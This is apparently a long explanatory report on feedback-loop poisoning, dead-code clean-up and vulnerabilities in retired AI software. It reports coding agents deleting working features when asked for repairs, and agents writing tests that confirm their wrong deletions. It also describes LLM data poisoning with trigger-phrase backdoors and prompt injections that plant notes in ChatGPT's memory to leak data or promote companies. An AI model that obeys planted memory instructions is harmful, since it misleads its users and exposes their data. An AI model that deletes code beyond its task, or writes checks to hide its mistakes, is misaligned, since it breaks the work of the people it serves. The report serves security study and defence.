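| False claim | Poisoned examples | Ordinary examples | Chose the claim without poisoning | Chose the claim after poisoning |
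|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 51% or 65% |
| Financial news | 200 | 1,800 | 34% | 81% |
| Financial news | 100 | 10,000 | 34% | 73% |

The higher figure for the animal came from including the target question in the attacker's prompts. The result in the last row is the most worrying because poisoned examples made up only about 1 per cent of the training set.

Each question offered two answers, however, so a model that guessed would choose the false one half the time. The rise from 5 to 51 per cent may mean only that training removed the model's preference for the true answer. That can't explain the other results, which are well above 50 per cent.

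The attack had much less effect on answers to open questions, which are closer to normal use. When asked what a wag was, the model returned to its earlier answers, even in tests with up to 5,000 examples, 40 per cent of them poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the false claim 16 per cent of the time. Insecure code was an exception, as only 200 poisoned examples made the model skip a security check in 60 per cent of its solutions to open coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than replacing a fact.

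The training method also mattered. Most tests used a method that learns from separate upvotes and downvotes. With a second method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the researchers report 11 per cent for multiple-choice questions and 5 per cent for open ones. They call these effects comparable to the first method's, but both figures are far smaller than 51 or 65 per cent.

Scores on a short general-knowledge test barely changed after the attacks, so an operator relying on that test would have noticed nothing. The researchers found the false claims because they knew what they had planted. They did not measure how long the claims would persist through further rounds of training.

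### A memory that anyone can write to

Some assistants keep a memory, a list of notes about the user that they read at the start of later conversations. Because the assistant writes these notes itself, the memory is a direct feedback loop, even without retraining. The loop becomes a problem when the assistant writes a note because of instructions in a web page rather than from the user.

Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a security researcher's blog post, describes three routes into the memory of OpenAI's ChatGPT: connected apps, uploaded documents and web pages. To plant a note there, an attacker needs only one text that the assistant will read. The note then stays until the user deletes it, as Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance* explains. In terms of loop gain, *b* is 1 while the note exists, because its influence doesn't fade from one conversation to the next.

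The researcher reported the problem to OpenAI in May 2024, and the company closed the report after classifying it as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. In June he demonstrated a planted note that made ChatGPT's Mac application send everything the user typed to an outside server. OpenAI blocked that leak in September, but web pages could still write notes (Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*). The security firm Radware later found another way to plant lasting instructions and extract data, according to SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT*. Researchers demonstrated these attacks, which are not known to have been used against users.

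Businesses have since tried something similar for advertising. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts designed to write promotional notes into assistants' memories. They came from 31 real companies, including a security vendor, and some concerned health or financial advice. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

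Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many succeeded. The results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft suggests finding such links by searching for words such as "remember" and "trusted", which would miss a prompt worded differently.

### Why the number can matter more than the share

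*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the danger of an attack depends on the attacker's share of the training data, which would make larger training sets safer. The paper came from a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up about one part in 620,000 of the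 training text.

A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so adding more of it does little to counteract the poisoned documents. Hillel and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their own results, where the number of poisoned votes also mattered more than the share. The shop can likewise expect a hundred fake clicks to have little effect on the score of a rain jacket that gets 10,000 honest clicks a week, but to determine the score of a tent-pole repair kit that gets three.

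The study didn't involve a feedback loop, and its result covers a narrow kind of attack. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour with little potential for harm, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. Souly and colleagues did find the same pattern when they trained existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. But they did not test whether behaviour planted in the initial training survives the later training that turns a model into a usable assistant. In a separate experiment, a trigger made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

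### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to limit how much any one user can contribute. Bursztein recommends capping the number of examples per user or giving each further example less weight. If the shop counts at most five clicks per customer each week, an attacker who needs 1,000 clicks in a week must control 200 accounts instead of one. But the shop also learns less from its most active customers. Bursztein warns too that limits per account encourage attackers to buy fake accounts, and the 1.1 million accounts that Ramachandran and colleagues found suggest that a determined spammer can get enough of them.

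The provider then has to find the fake accounts, and it will make some mistakes. Ramachandran and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.17 per cent. If that is the share of honest accounts flagged by mistake, a provider with 100 million honest users would wrongly suspect 170,000 of them. Ignoring these users' votes would do little harm compared with closing their accounts.

Delaying training on new feedback helps only if somebody uses the time to check the data. If the shop waited four weeks before training on clicks, it could first remove those from accounts that turned out to be fake. But its recommender would keep promoting rain jackets well into a heatwave, because the newest clicks it had learned from would be four weeks old. A delay is worse for a spam filter, because a new spam campaign may be over before the filter learns about it.

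Held-out data can catch an attack that gets past these limits. Bursztein recommends a "golden" set of carefully chosen examples that every new model must classify correctly before launch. Users must not be able to change the set, so the operator has to pay staff to label the examples and keep them up to date. The set also protects only what it covers. If the shop's golden set contains 500 of its 10,000 products and an attacker picks one product at random, the chance that the set includes it is only 5 per cent. A hidden trigger phrase is even harder to catch, because the operator would have to guess it.

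Bursztein also suggests running the old and new models on the same traffic and comparing their outputs. This covers every product that visitors see, but the shop would have to work out which differences are legitimate. The comparison would also miss a slow attack that changed each week's model only slightly, unless the shop kept a much older model to compare against.

After an attack, it helps to know where each training example came from. If the shop stores the account, date and channel with every click, it can delete everything from a fake account or from the newsletter, but it must then store and protect more personal data. Deletion alone may not undo the damage. Suppose fake clicks add 1 percentage point to a jacket's share every week for four weeks, at a loop gain of 0.9. The share ends up 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44 points too high. If the shop deletes all the fake clicks and retrains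 on the latest week, about 2.44 points remain, because honest visitors were clicking on what the distorted model showed them. The shop would need to return to a model from before the attack and exclude the whole month's clicks, including honest ones. To do that, it must also have recorded which version of the model filled each page.

An assistant's memory needs different controls. Microsoft lists filters for known attacks, separation of the user's instructions from outside content, and a page where users can read and delete stored notes. Few people are likely to check that page often, and those who do might mistake a planted note that a company is a trusted source for something they once said. Asking the user to approve each note would be safer but would interrupt ordinary conversations. Labelling each note with the web page that led to it would interrupt them less and make a planted note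 easier to recognise.

### Do real systems already filter this out?

The risk may be smaller than laboratory attacks suggest, because large operators rarely train on raw feedback. Gmail combines several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so an attacker who misleads one part may still fail to get spam through. Hillel and colleagues did not filter the feedback they used, and they acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not test. Their attack also relied on unusual requests to choose between two supplied answers, which a provider could probably detect and discard. There seems to be no public case of outsiders' votes changing the facts that a commercial language model gives to other users.

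Anthropic adds that attackers have more trouble getting any particular document into the training data than producing enough documents. It considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to act first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. That advantage depends on the defender knowing where to look, and nobody would inspect the jacket maker's newsletter clicks as they arrived.

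The spam cases show that feedback attacks occur outside the laboratory and that a large provider's existing methods could fail to detect them, but they don't show how well the attacks worked. Spammers returned to Gmail at least four times, perhaps because false reports helped them, or perhaps only because filing reports took almost no effort.

Combining users' votes is a good defence on subjects that many people vote on. It is weaker on an obscure product or an invented animal, where the attacker may be the only voter. It can't protect an assistant's memory, because each user has a separate one and there are no other users' notes in it to outvote a planted note.

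## 2017 to 2026: finding and deleting unused branches

Engineers can delete dead code paths, which is a more permanent fix than those for feedback loops, but it is hard to know which branches nobody needs. Since 2017, several large companies have described systems that combine evidence about which parts of a program call one another, which parts run, and how long each flag has stayed the same.

### Following the calls

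Static analysis examines a program without running it. A tool starts where execution can begin, such as the function that builds the outdoor shop's front page, and follows every call from there. Any function it doesn't reach is unreachable code, if the tool can detect every call.

The tool has to follow calls through the whole program. Suppose two old functions at the shop call each other, and nothing else calls either of them. A tool that only checks whether each function has a caller would keep both. Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) reports that the company at first judged each item of code separately. After it began analysing the whole network of calls, it removed nearly 50 per cent more dead code from one of its largest codebases.

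Even a complete analysis of the calls would keep the shop's abandoned regional ranking, because it doesn't take the flag's setting into account.

### Counting what runs

Engineers can instead count how often each branch runs in the live system. Feathers, in *Strategic Code Deletion*, suggests adding a probe, a single line that records a marker whenever the branch runs. If the marker stops appearing, the branch is probably no longer used.

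The count should include every run. If the shop recorded only one request in 1,000 to save storage, a branch that ran 100 times in three months would have about a 90 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of going unrecorded.

Google tracks the use of whole programs by logging the time whenever an internal program starts. A system called Sensenmann proposes deleting programs that have not run for a long time, along with any shared code that only they used. It has to ignore test runs, because Google's automated tests keep running old code whether or not anyone uses it, and counting them would protect everything that has a test (Norman, 2023). Sensenmann therefore tries to match each piece of shared code with its test and delete the two together. Some programs run in places that send no logs, so engineers have to list them as exceptions. By 2023 Sensenmann was submitting over 1,000 deletions a week and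 had removed nearly 5 per cent of Google's C++ code.

Code that nobody needs can still have a usage count above zero. Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023) gives the example of a discontinued product that still receives one request a day, and treats the deletion date as a business decision.

### A branch that runs once a year

A third kind of evidence comes from the system that stores the flags, which records when somebody last changed each one and whether all users now take the same path. But a flag can look abandoned while a colleague still relies on it.

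Suppose the shop has another function, `rank_clearance`, which puts leftover winter stock first during the January sale. A scheduled job turns its flag on for one week each year. On 1 October the engineers look for code to delete, and find the following:

| Function | Has a caller | Runs in past 90 days | Flag last changed | Still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rank_by_clicks` | Yes | 3,600,000 | 2 years ago | Yes |
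| `rank_by_region` | Yes | 0 | 2 years ago | No |
| `rank_clearance` | Yes | 0 | 9 months ago | Yes, in January |

Static analysis would keep all three functions. A rule that deletes code after 90 days without a run or a change to the flag would remove the last two, and the shop would discover the mistake on the first day of the sale. A 90-day window chosen at a random time of year would overlap with the sale only about one time in four.

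Counting for 13 months would reveal the annual job, but it would also keep every truly dead branch ten months longer. The engineers could find the job sooner by searching the shop's scheduled tasks for the flag's name. Finding it would be easier still if the flag's creator had recorded its purpose and the next date the shop would need it.

Code with even longer gaps between uses may not be worth keeping. Meta concludes that engineers should usually delete a feature built for an event that happens once every few years, then build a new one for the next event.

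### Piranha at Uber

Uber automated the clean-up of flags with a tool called Piranha. *Introducing Piranha* (Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan, 2020) describes a weekly process that starts with a list of flags that appear to have settled on one side and that nobody has changed for a set period, such as eight weeks. Piranha receives each flag's name, the side to keep and the name of the developer who created the flag.

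Piranha then replaces every check of the flag with a fixed "true" or "false" and simplifies the code around it. At the outdoor shop, the check of `regional_ranking` would become "false", and the condition would shrink to `products = rank_by_clicks(visitor)`. Piranha also deletes tests that apply only to the removed branch. It might leave the function `rank_by_region` in the program, because its developers decided that a full analysis of what becomes unreachable would take too much work. But ordinary static analysis can find the function once nothing calls it.

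The flag's creator reviews the result and can accept it, edit it, or reject it and mark the flag as still needed. Sometimes the creator has left the company or changed teams, and a separate program sends reminders about changes that nobody has dealt with.

From December 2017 to May 2019, Piranha produced changes for 1,381 flags, about 17 per cent of Uber's total. Developers accepted 65 per cent of these changes without editing them, edited or rejected about 23 per cent, and had not yet dealt with the rest. By March 2020 Uber had used Piranha to remove around 2,000 flags.

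The 2020 version of Piranha did not handle flags that hold a number instead of "on" or "off", because they were less common in Uber's apps and supporting them would have taken much more work. A flag in a recommender might well hold a number, such as the weight given to a product's popularity.

### Meta's staged deletion

Meta's system, SCARF, deletes unused code and stored data, and combines static analysis with records of what runs. For example, a program might contain a table that links the web address "/photos/" to the code for a photo page. Static analysis alone can't establish that the page is unused, because somebody might visit the address. If Meta's logs show that the address never receives a request, SCARF can delete the table entry and all the code that only the photo page used.

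SCARF sends most deletions to engineers for review, but in some programming languages Meta trusts the analysis enough to accept changes automatically. In five years the system deleted over 100 million lines of code in more than 370,000 changes, an average of about 270 lines each. *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023) reports a similar total, over 104 million lines, but "in the last year alone". Two of Meta's posts give five years for the code deletions and one year for the data deletions, so the paper's summary may have merged the two periods.

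Some of SCARF's wrong deletions have reached Meta's live systems. Meta doesn't say how many, so the totals of deleted code don't show how safe SCARF's deletions are.

Deleting data takes more care than deleting code, because deleted code remains in the version history while a deleted table may be gone for good. Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023) describes how SCARF first checks that no code refers to the data and that no live program reads them. It then notifies the responsible team and waits for objections, but does not require a reply. Next it blocks all reading and writing for a set period, so that any program that still needs the data fails while the data still exist. It then deletes the data, though many of Meta's systems keep backups for a while afterwards.

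The blocking stage would have to last until January to protect the shop's January sale. If the shop blocked the clearance data in July and deleted them in September, nothing would fail before the deletion to show that the sale needed them.

SCARF removes the code that writes to a table before it removes the table, because otherwise the code may create new data that engineers have to delete again. SCARF also won't delete anything that existing code could still use, so one forgotten debugging script can keep a large store of data from being deleted.

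### Testing a model's inputs

Code that prepares an input for a model may run millions of times a day and still be useless if the input doesn't improve the model's predictions. Breck, Cai and colleagues, in *The ML Test Score* (2017), suggest training a set of models, each with a different input removed, and comparing them with the full model. If accuracy stays the same without an input, the team can consider deleting both the input and the code that produces it.

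Removing one input at a time can mislead when two inputs carry the same information. Suppose the shop's model receives the old and new product numbers and predicts 80 per cent of clicks correctly. It still scores 80 per cent without the old numbers, because it can use the new ones, and nearly 80 per cent without the new numbers, because most products have both. An engineer who deleted both as useless might see accuracy fall to 71 per cent. Testing the removal of every pair would reveal this, but with 40 inputs that would mean training 780 models instead of 40. Breck and colleagues also suggest training models on only one or two inputs, which would show that either kind of product number is useful by itself.

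Average accuracy can also hide the damage. If older jackets account for 2 per cent of visits and the model becomes 20 points less accurate for them, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points. Breck and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy separately for important groups, such as users in one country.

After a successful test, the shop still has to switch to the newly trained model before deleting the code that supplies the input. The test shows that the new model performs well enough without the input, but the model in live use may still give it considerable weight. After the deletion, the shop can no longer safely return to any earlier model that uses the input.

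Deletion can also cause a mismatch between training and live use, which engineers call training/serving skew. The shop might count each customer's jacket purchases with one program for training and a faster one for live visitors. Suppose an engineer deletes an old-looking branch of the live program that subtracts returned goods. Both programs still run without errors, but a customer who bought four jackets and returned three now counts as having bought four, while the model was trained on data that counts such a customer as having bought one.

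To catch this, Breck and colleagues advise teams to save a sample of the inputs the live model received and check that each is identical to the value the training program calculates for the same case. They interviewed 36 teams at Google and found that this was one of the checks teams were least likely to have, partly because it is difficult to build. Such mismatches had caused problems for many of the teams.

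### Functions called by name, settings files and prompts

Machine-learning programs often let researchers choose a method in a settings file, so that they can start an experiment without changing the program. In Python, the language most of these programs use, the shop's developers might write:

```
method = settings["ranking"]
ranker = globals()["rank_by_" + method]
products = ranker(visitor)
```

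If the settings file contains the word "clicks", the program joins it to "rank_by_" and calls the function with that name. Static analysis finds no call to `rank_by_clicks` or `rank_by_region`, so it may make the opposite mistake and report both as unreachable, even though one of them fills the front page.

As a precaution, Meta also searches all its code for the name of anything it plans to delete. The search can find a function's full name in a settings file or a piece of text, but it would miss the function in this case because the full name exists only while the program runs. Either a probe inside each function or a rule that settings files must contain complete names would solve this problem.

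Anyone examining a system from outside has even less information. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examines the recommender code that the social network X, formerly Twitter, has published. X rebuilt its "For You" feed around a single process in 2025 but left three processes from 2023 in the published files. The audit found that those files refer to 36 settings that the current version doesn't define anywhere, including 17 weights that the 2023 ranking gave to different kinds of engagement. All 36 appear in the July 2023 version. The auditors found nothing that still runs the old processes, and they say that without this check they would have reported on mechanisms that X no longer uses.

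Prompts are harder to check than Python code or settings files. Suppose the shop adds a chatbot whose prompt includes the sentence "Offer 10 per cent off tents during the spring sale", and nobody deletes it after the sale. No compiler reads the prompt, so no tool can report that the sentence is obsolete. Counting how often each sentence is used doesn't help either, because the model receives the whole prompt with every question, including the parts that don't affect the answer.

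The shop could adapt the input-removal test by deleting one sentence from the prompt, asking the chatbot a set of saved questions and comparing the answers. It would have to ask each question several times, since the model may answer the same prompt differently each time. The test could again miss rare cases. If a sentence matters in one conversation in 1,000, a random sample of 500 conversations has only a 39 per cent chance of including one where it matters.

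### Coding agents that remove flags

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run tests. Agents can follow a flag through code that fixed rules don't cover. At DoorDash, a flag's name, the function that reads it and the condition that depends on it are usually in different files, which made rule-based tools such as Piranha unsuitable.

Chandratre and Datar of DoorDash describe a system in which one agent looks up a flag's live setting and proposes which branch to keep. After an engineer confirms the choice, another agent edits the code, runs the tests and submits the change for review. For the 50 most recent flags, engineers accepted 31 changes as first written and 14 after a minor revision. The other five needed substantial help from an engineer.

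Each flag cost an average of $4.79 and took 13.8 minutes. At that price, clearing DoorDash's 1,659 stale flags would cost about $8,000, not counting engineers' time reviewing the changes. If one flag in ten again needed substantial help, engineers would have to finish about 166 of them.

In all five failures, the agent removed most of the dead code but missed one or two steps in a long chain of calls. It handled all six simple flags on the first attempt but only 11 of the 26 complex ones. Chandratre and Datar saw no bugs from the 50 changes, though they don't say how long they watched for them. An engineer confirmed each flag's final value, so the trial did not test whether an agent can decide on its own which code is dead.

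*RepoClean* (2026) tests something closer to that decision. It gives agents cases from the histories of real projects and requires them to remove obsolete code while keeping whatever current code still needs. It measures whether the program still passes its tests and what share of the lines deleted in the reference solution the agent also deleted. Both measures are necessary because an agent could pass the tests by deleting nothing, or score 100 per cent on the second measure by deleting everything.

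Some agents in the benchmark misjudged what to keep, and their own tests could reinforce the mistake. An agent that wrongly treated the shop's clearance ranking as no longer needed might write a test to confirm that the function was gone. That test would pass even though deleting the function would break the January sale.

Agents may also delete working features when asked to do something else. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) gave agents code changes with planted violations of a project's rules and asked for repairs. Some agents removed the feature that contained the violation. When an outside program checked for deletions and reported them, agents generally kept the feature and rewrote it, although the check missed two deletions.

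### Whether agents leave more unused code

Agents also write new code, and some of it duplicates existing code, which can lead to dead code later. If the shop's agent writes a second version of `rank_by_clicks` and later work uses only the new one, the old one becomes another forgotten branch.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, gave agents 75 projects, each with five successive tasks. They counted a function as duplicated if an agent didn't call it but wrote code that called at least 80 per cent of the functions it calls. The share of projects containing a duplicate rose from 13.8 per cent after the first task to 50.8 per cent after the fifth, while the share of tests passed barely changed.

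The measure is cumulative, so a project with one duplicate counts in every later round, and this increase doesn't show that agents duplicated more code as the projects grew. If the chance of adding a duplicate had stayed at 13.8 per cent per task, about 52 per cent of projects would have contained one after five tasks, slightly more than the researchers found. Better evidence of a decline is that agents called 83.9 per cent of the relevant functions in their own earlier code at first but 69.1 per cent by the fifth task, even though they had read nearly all of them.

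Comparisons with human programmers support this but have weaknesses. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) report that the share of duplicated or wasteful lines was 2.3 times as high in agents' code as in 473 public projects. But they based many of their 137 rules for spotting wasteful lines on habits they saw in agents, so the rules may miss wasteful habits more typical of people. Telling agents to write cleaner code lowered the share at the start but didn't slow its growth.

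Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, compared changes that agents and people made to the same project. They scored each change by the closest match between any function it added and an existing one. Agents averaged 0.287 and people 0.153. But a change that adds many functions has more chances of a high score, and the comparison covers only one project. In a larger set of projects, people removed about 26 lines of code per change and agents about 17, but the researchers do not mark that difference as statistically significant.

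Agents also leave behind code that nothing uses. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) examined 302,579 changes written by AI tools and found new problems in 9.1 per cent of them. Unused variables, parameters and arguments made up about 11 per cent of the 484,366 problems. These totals can't show that agents are worse than human programmers without a matching count for humans. Developers remove some of the excess code before it enters a project, and *What to Cut?* (2026) tries to predict which agent-written functions reviewers will delete.

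Agents' habits may partly come from their training data. *DCE-LLM* (2025) found dead code in over 45 per cent of the Java programs in CodeNet, a large public collection of code, and nothing there marks that code as dead.

Agents did better than people on another measure, suspicious security patterns. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 37,623 changes by five commercial agents with a matched set by people. The odds that a change contained such a pattern were 0.63 times as high for agents. If 10 per cent of human changes contained one, about 6.5 per cent of agents' changes would. Part of the difference arose because agents less often used `eval`, which runs text as code, and similar constructs. These can hide calls from static analysis, so agents' code may be easier to clean up in this respect. The changes date from December 2024 to July 2025, and newer agents may behave differently.

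### Deleting a branch or keeping it as a fallback

Engineers may have reasons to keep an old branch even after everyone has stopped using it. If the shop's new recommender fails, switching back to the old click ranking takes seconds. Uber keeps some flags as kill switches for minor features that could otherwise crash the whole app. Engineers can restore deleted code from the version history, but this takes longer, and the old code may no longer work with the rest of the program.

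Clean-up also takes time from other work. *Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (2025) argues that engineers should concentrate on risky code they change often, not on code that is rarely changed and has never been involved in an outage. That is sensible advice for code a company intends to keep, but using it to find dangerous code would have missed Power Peg, which caused no trouble until Knight reused its flag.

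A fallback is useful only if it still works. Suppose each week's changes to the shop's program have a 2 per cent chance of breaking the old ranking. If the shop doesn't run the old ranking for two years, the chance that it still works is 0.98¹⁰⁴, or about 12 per cent. If the shop runs it every four weeks and repairs any fault it finds, the chance never falls below about 92 per cent. Breck and colleagues similarly advise operators of models to practise returning to an earlier version when there is no emergency. The practice should include the switch itself, since an emergency switch can also fail, as one did in 2025.

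The shop could keep the old ranking working by using it for 1 per cent of visitors all year. A fault would then show up within hours, and the run-time counts would stop the clean-up system from proposing the branch for deletion. But those visitors would see a less useful front page, and engineers would have to update two rankings whenever the product data changed. They would also have to fix security holes in both, which is easy to neglect in old code. The retired engine in vLLM, a program for running language models, was a later example.

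## 2025 to 2026: security holes in retired AI software

In 2025, researchers reported security holes in old code still included in vLLM, which runs language models, and in PyTorch and Keras, which developers use to build and train models. Each flaw received a CVE number (a standard public identifier) and a severity score from 0 to 10.

### How loading a file can run code

A trained model consists mostly of numbers. A program stores it by writing the numbers and some other objects to a file, and deserialization turns the file back into objects. Some formats, such as JSON, can hold only data. Python's pickle format holds instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these can make Python call a function while loading the file, even one that has nothing to do with the model.

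This is convenient for an engineer who reloads her own work. But suppose the outdoor shop downloads a free model that recognises jackets in customers' photos. If an attacker made the file, just loading it could run the attacker's commands with the same access as the shop's own program. Unpickling a network message carries the same risk. Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks, considers pickle acceptable in a tightly controlled environment but dangerous on an open network.

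### An old archive format in PyTorch

PyTorch's loading function has a setting called `weights_only`, which should prevent a file from running code. A flaw made public on 18 April 2025 as CVE-2025-32434 let a file run code anyway. In OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, the person who found and demonstrated the flaw points out that PyTorch's official documentation described loading with this setting as safe.

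The setting did not protect users from files in an old archive format called tar. PyTorch had only an unsafe way to load these files, and used it even when the user had asked for protection, as a contributor explains in Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch* (2025). A simplified sketch shows the structure of the mistake:

```
def load(file, weights_only):
    if is_old_archive(file):
        return load_old_archive(file)
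    return load_current(file, weights_only)
```

The call to `load_old_archive` leaves out the safety setting. It doesn't matter whether the shop has ever used the old format, because the attacker makes the file and chooses its format.

The flaw affects all PyTorch versions before 2.6.0. GitLab's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) scores it 9.8, and *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also gives a score of 9.3 under a newer version of the scoring system. PyTorch 2.6.0 added a check that stops the unsafe loading when the setting is on.

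Users do not always get a fix when developers publish it. In December 2025, eight months after the flaw became public, the contributor on Red Hat's bug tracker noted that Fedora 42, a Linux distribution, still shipped a vulnerable version of PyTorch. He proposed a patch.

The newer, protected `weights_only` loader has also had a security flaw. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes the flaw, which has a severity of 8.8 and lets a malicious file corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code. Removing every old format would therefore not have made it safe to load files from strangers. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) links to PyTorch 2.10.0, which presumably contains the fix.

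### A safety setting that Keras did not apply

Keras had a similar fault, published in September 2025 as CVE-2025-9905. Its `safe_mode` setting, on by default, blocks a model file from supplying its own Python code. Keras opened files ending in `.h5` or `.hdf5` with an older loader, but did not pass the setting to it and gave no warning. The flaw affected versions 3.0.0 to 3.11.2, and version 3.11.3 fixed it, according to OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025).

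Unlike PyTorch's documentation, the Keras documentation disclosed the gap, stating that `safe_mode` applied only to the newer Keras format. The finder accepts that the behaviour was in some sense intentional but argues that it misled users. He asked several colleagues, all security researchers, what they would expect, and none expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation. The sample was small and informal, but security researchers are unusually likely to notice such a gap. He proposed that Keras stop with an error whenever someone requests protection that the file format doesn't support.

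OSV lists a severity of 8.7, while *CVE-2025-9905 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, shows Google's score of 7.3. The scores differ partly because Google rated the attack as harder to carry out.

Keras deliberately keeps its old loader so that people can open older models, so the loader is not dead code. The finder describes the format as still widely used. Deleting the loader would have closed the hole but left those users unable to open their files. A company with old models could convert them once, on a computer with no network connection or private data, and then refuse the old format everywhere else.

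### The old engine in vLLM

In vLLM, the security hole was in the old engine, V0, the part of the program that schedules requests and runs the model. The developers had made its replacement, V1, the default in version 0.8.0, but V0 remained available.

Some language models are too large for one computer, so vLLM can split each layer's calculations across several. Under V0, a primary computer sent messages to the others, which unpickled whatever arrived. An attacker who controlled the primary computer could therefore run code on the others. An attacker elsewhere on the local network might be able to do the same by redirecting the traffic. OSV's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) gives this flaw a severity of 8.0.

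The maintainers disclosed the flaw on 6 May 2025 and said they would not fix it, because V0 was off by default, they did not expect many people to split a model across computers this way, and the repair would be "fairly invasive". They advised anyone with such a setup to run it on a secure network.

V0 may not have been off by default for everyone. The changelog for vLLM 0.10.0 includes one change that made V1 the default on AMD GPUs and another that sent some models on CPUs back to V0. Before the first change, some AMD users were probably running V0 without having chosen it.

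### When vLLM removed the old engine

GitHub Advisory Database's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2025), last updated in December 2025, lists version 0.10.0 as patched, but its text still includes the maintainers' decision not to fix the flaw. Oligo, which found the flaw, counts the switch to V1 as a fix, whereas The Hacker News (2025) describes the problem as not fixed but addressed by the new default.

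The developers' own release notes give a clearer history:

| Version | What the developers announced about V0 |
|---|---|
| 0.9.2 (July 2025) | Last version with V0's code and features intact |
| 0.10.0 | Start of the clean-up, with several parts removed |
| 0.11.0 | Removal complete, leaving V1 as the only engine |
| 0.12.0 | Further V0 leftovers deprecated |

The release notes for vLLM 0.10.0 list the removed parts, including V0's support for several kinds of processor, but not the code that handles messages between computers. The notes therefore don't support the claim that 0.10.0 removed the vulnerable code. Version 0.11.0 was the first that vLLM described as free of V0, but the project was still retiring V0 components after that release.

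vLLM has removed V0, but its current documentation still includes the source file where GitHub's entry locates the flaw, along with the file's message queue. Removing an engine can thus leave behind code that the engine used. GitLab's *CVE-2024-11041* (2025) described unsafe unpickling in the same queue in March 2025, two months before the V0 advisory. The file's presence doesn't show that the hole is still open, because the maintainers state that the flaw does not affect V1.

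Version 0.10.0 also introduced a check to stop developers from adding pickle imports to vLLM, but the check doesn't remove pickle code already there.

### Was it reasonable not to fix V0?

The maintainers had a good case for not repairing V0. Repairing it would have delayed V1 or the removal of V0, and an invasive change could have introduced new faults into an engine they were about to delete. Deleting V0 would also remove holes that nobody had found yet. Most attackers would first need access to the local network, so the advice to secure it was useful.

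But a small share of users can still be many organisations. If 20,000 organisations ran vLLM and 1 in 200 used the vulnerable setup, that would be 100 clusters of expensive computers. Their operators would have learned of the risk only by reading the advisory, and V0 remained intact for at least two months after the advisory appeared. Oligo found thousands of unencrypted connections on the public internet that used the same messaging software, ZeroMQ, but it doesn't say how many belonged to vLLM, let alone to V0.

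Other projects repaired similar flaws. NVIDIA made its TensorRT-LLM software check that each message came from a sender with the right secret key. Modular, another AI software company, replaced pickle in its Max Server with a format that holds only data. A repair was therefore possible, but these examples don't show how much work it would have taken in V0.

The code had also spread beyond vLLM. The vulnerable file in SGLang, another program for running language models, begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server contains code adapted from both. Deleting V0 from vLLM could not fix these copies. In late 2025, Oligo considered SGLang's fixes incomplete and reported that Microsoft's research program Sarathi-Serve, which had the same kind of flaw, remained vulnerable.

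The maintainers could have made V0 refuse to run across several computers unless the operator typed an explicit acceptance of the risk. This would not have fixed the hole, but it would have taken less work than a fix and prevented anyone from running the vulnerable setup by accident.

### A forgotten login at McHire

An old user account can expose a system in the same way as old code. Ninety per cent of McDonald's franchisees use the hiring website McHire, according to *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, a post on ian.sh by the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry. Applicants talk to Olivia, a chatbot built by Paradox.ai.

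On 30 June 2025, Carroll and Curry reported that they had logged in to McHire with "123456" as both username and password. This made them administrators of a test restaurant whose only employees were Paradox staff. They then found that the site identified each applicant's chat by a number and did not check whether the logged-in user was allowed to see that chat. When they lowered the number, the site returned another applicant's name and contact details.

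The researchers estimate that the flaws exposed more than 64 million applicants. They did not download that many records, and appear to have based the estimate on the number on their own test application, which was about 64 million. Paradox objects in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that the records were chats rather than job applications, and that most contained no personal information. Five of the seven records the researchers downloaded did contain personal information, but that sample is too small to test the company's claim.

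Both sides agree that the account was vulnerable because Paradox never updated its password after tightening the company's password rules. Nobody had logged in since 2019, and Paradox admits it should have removed the account. The company's penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system, had missed the problem. The password stopped working within two hours of the report.

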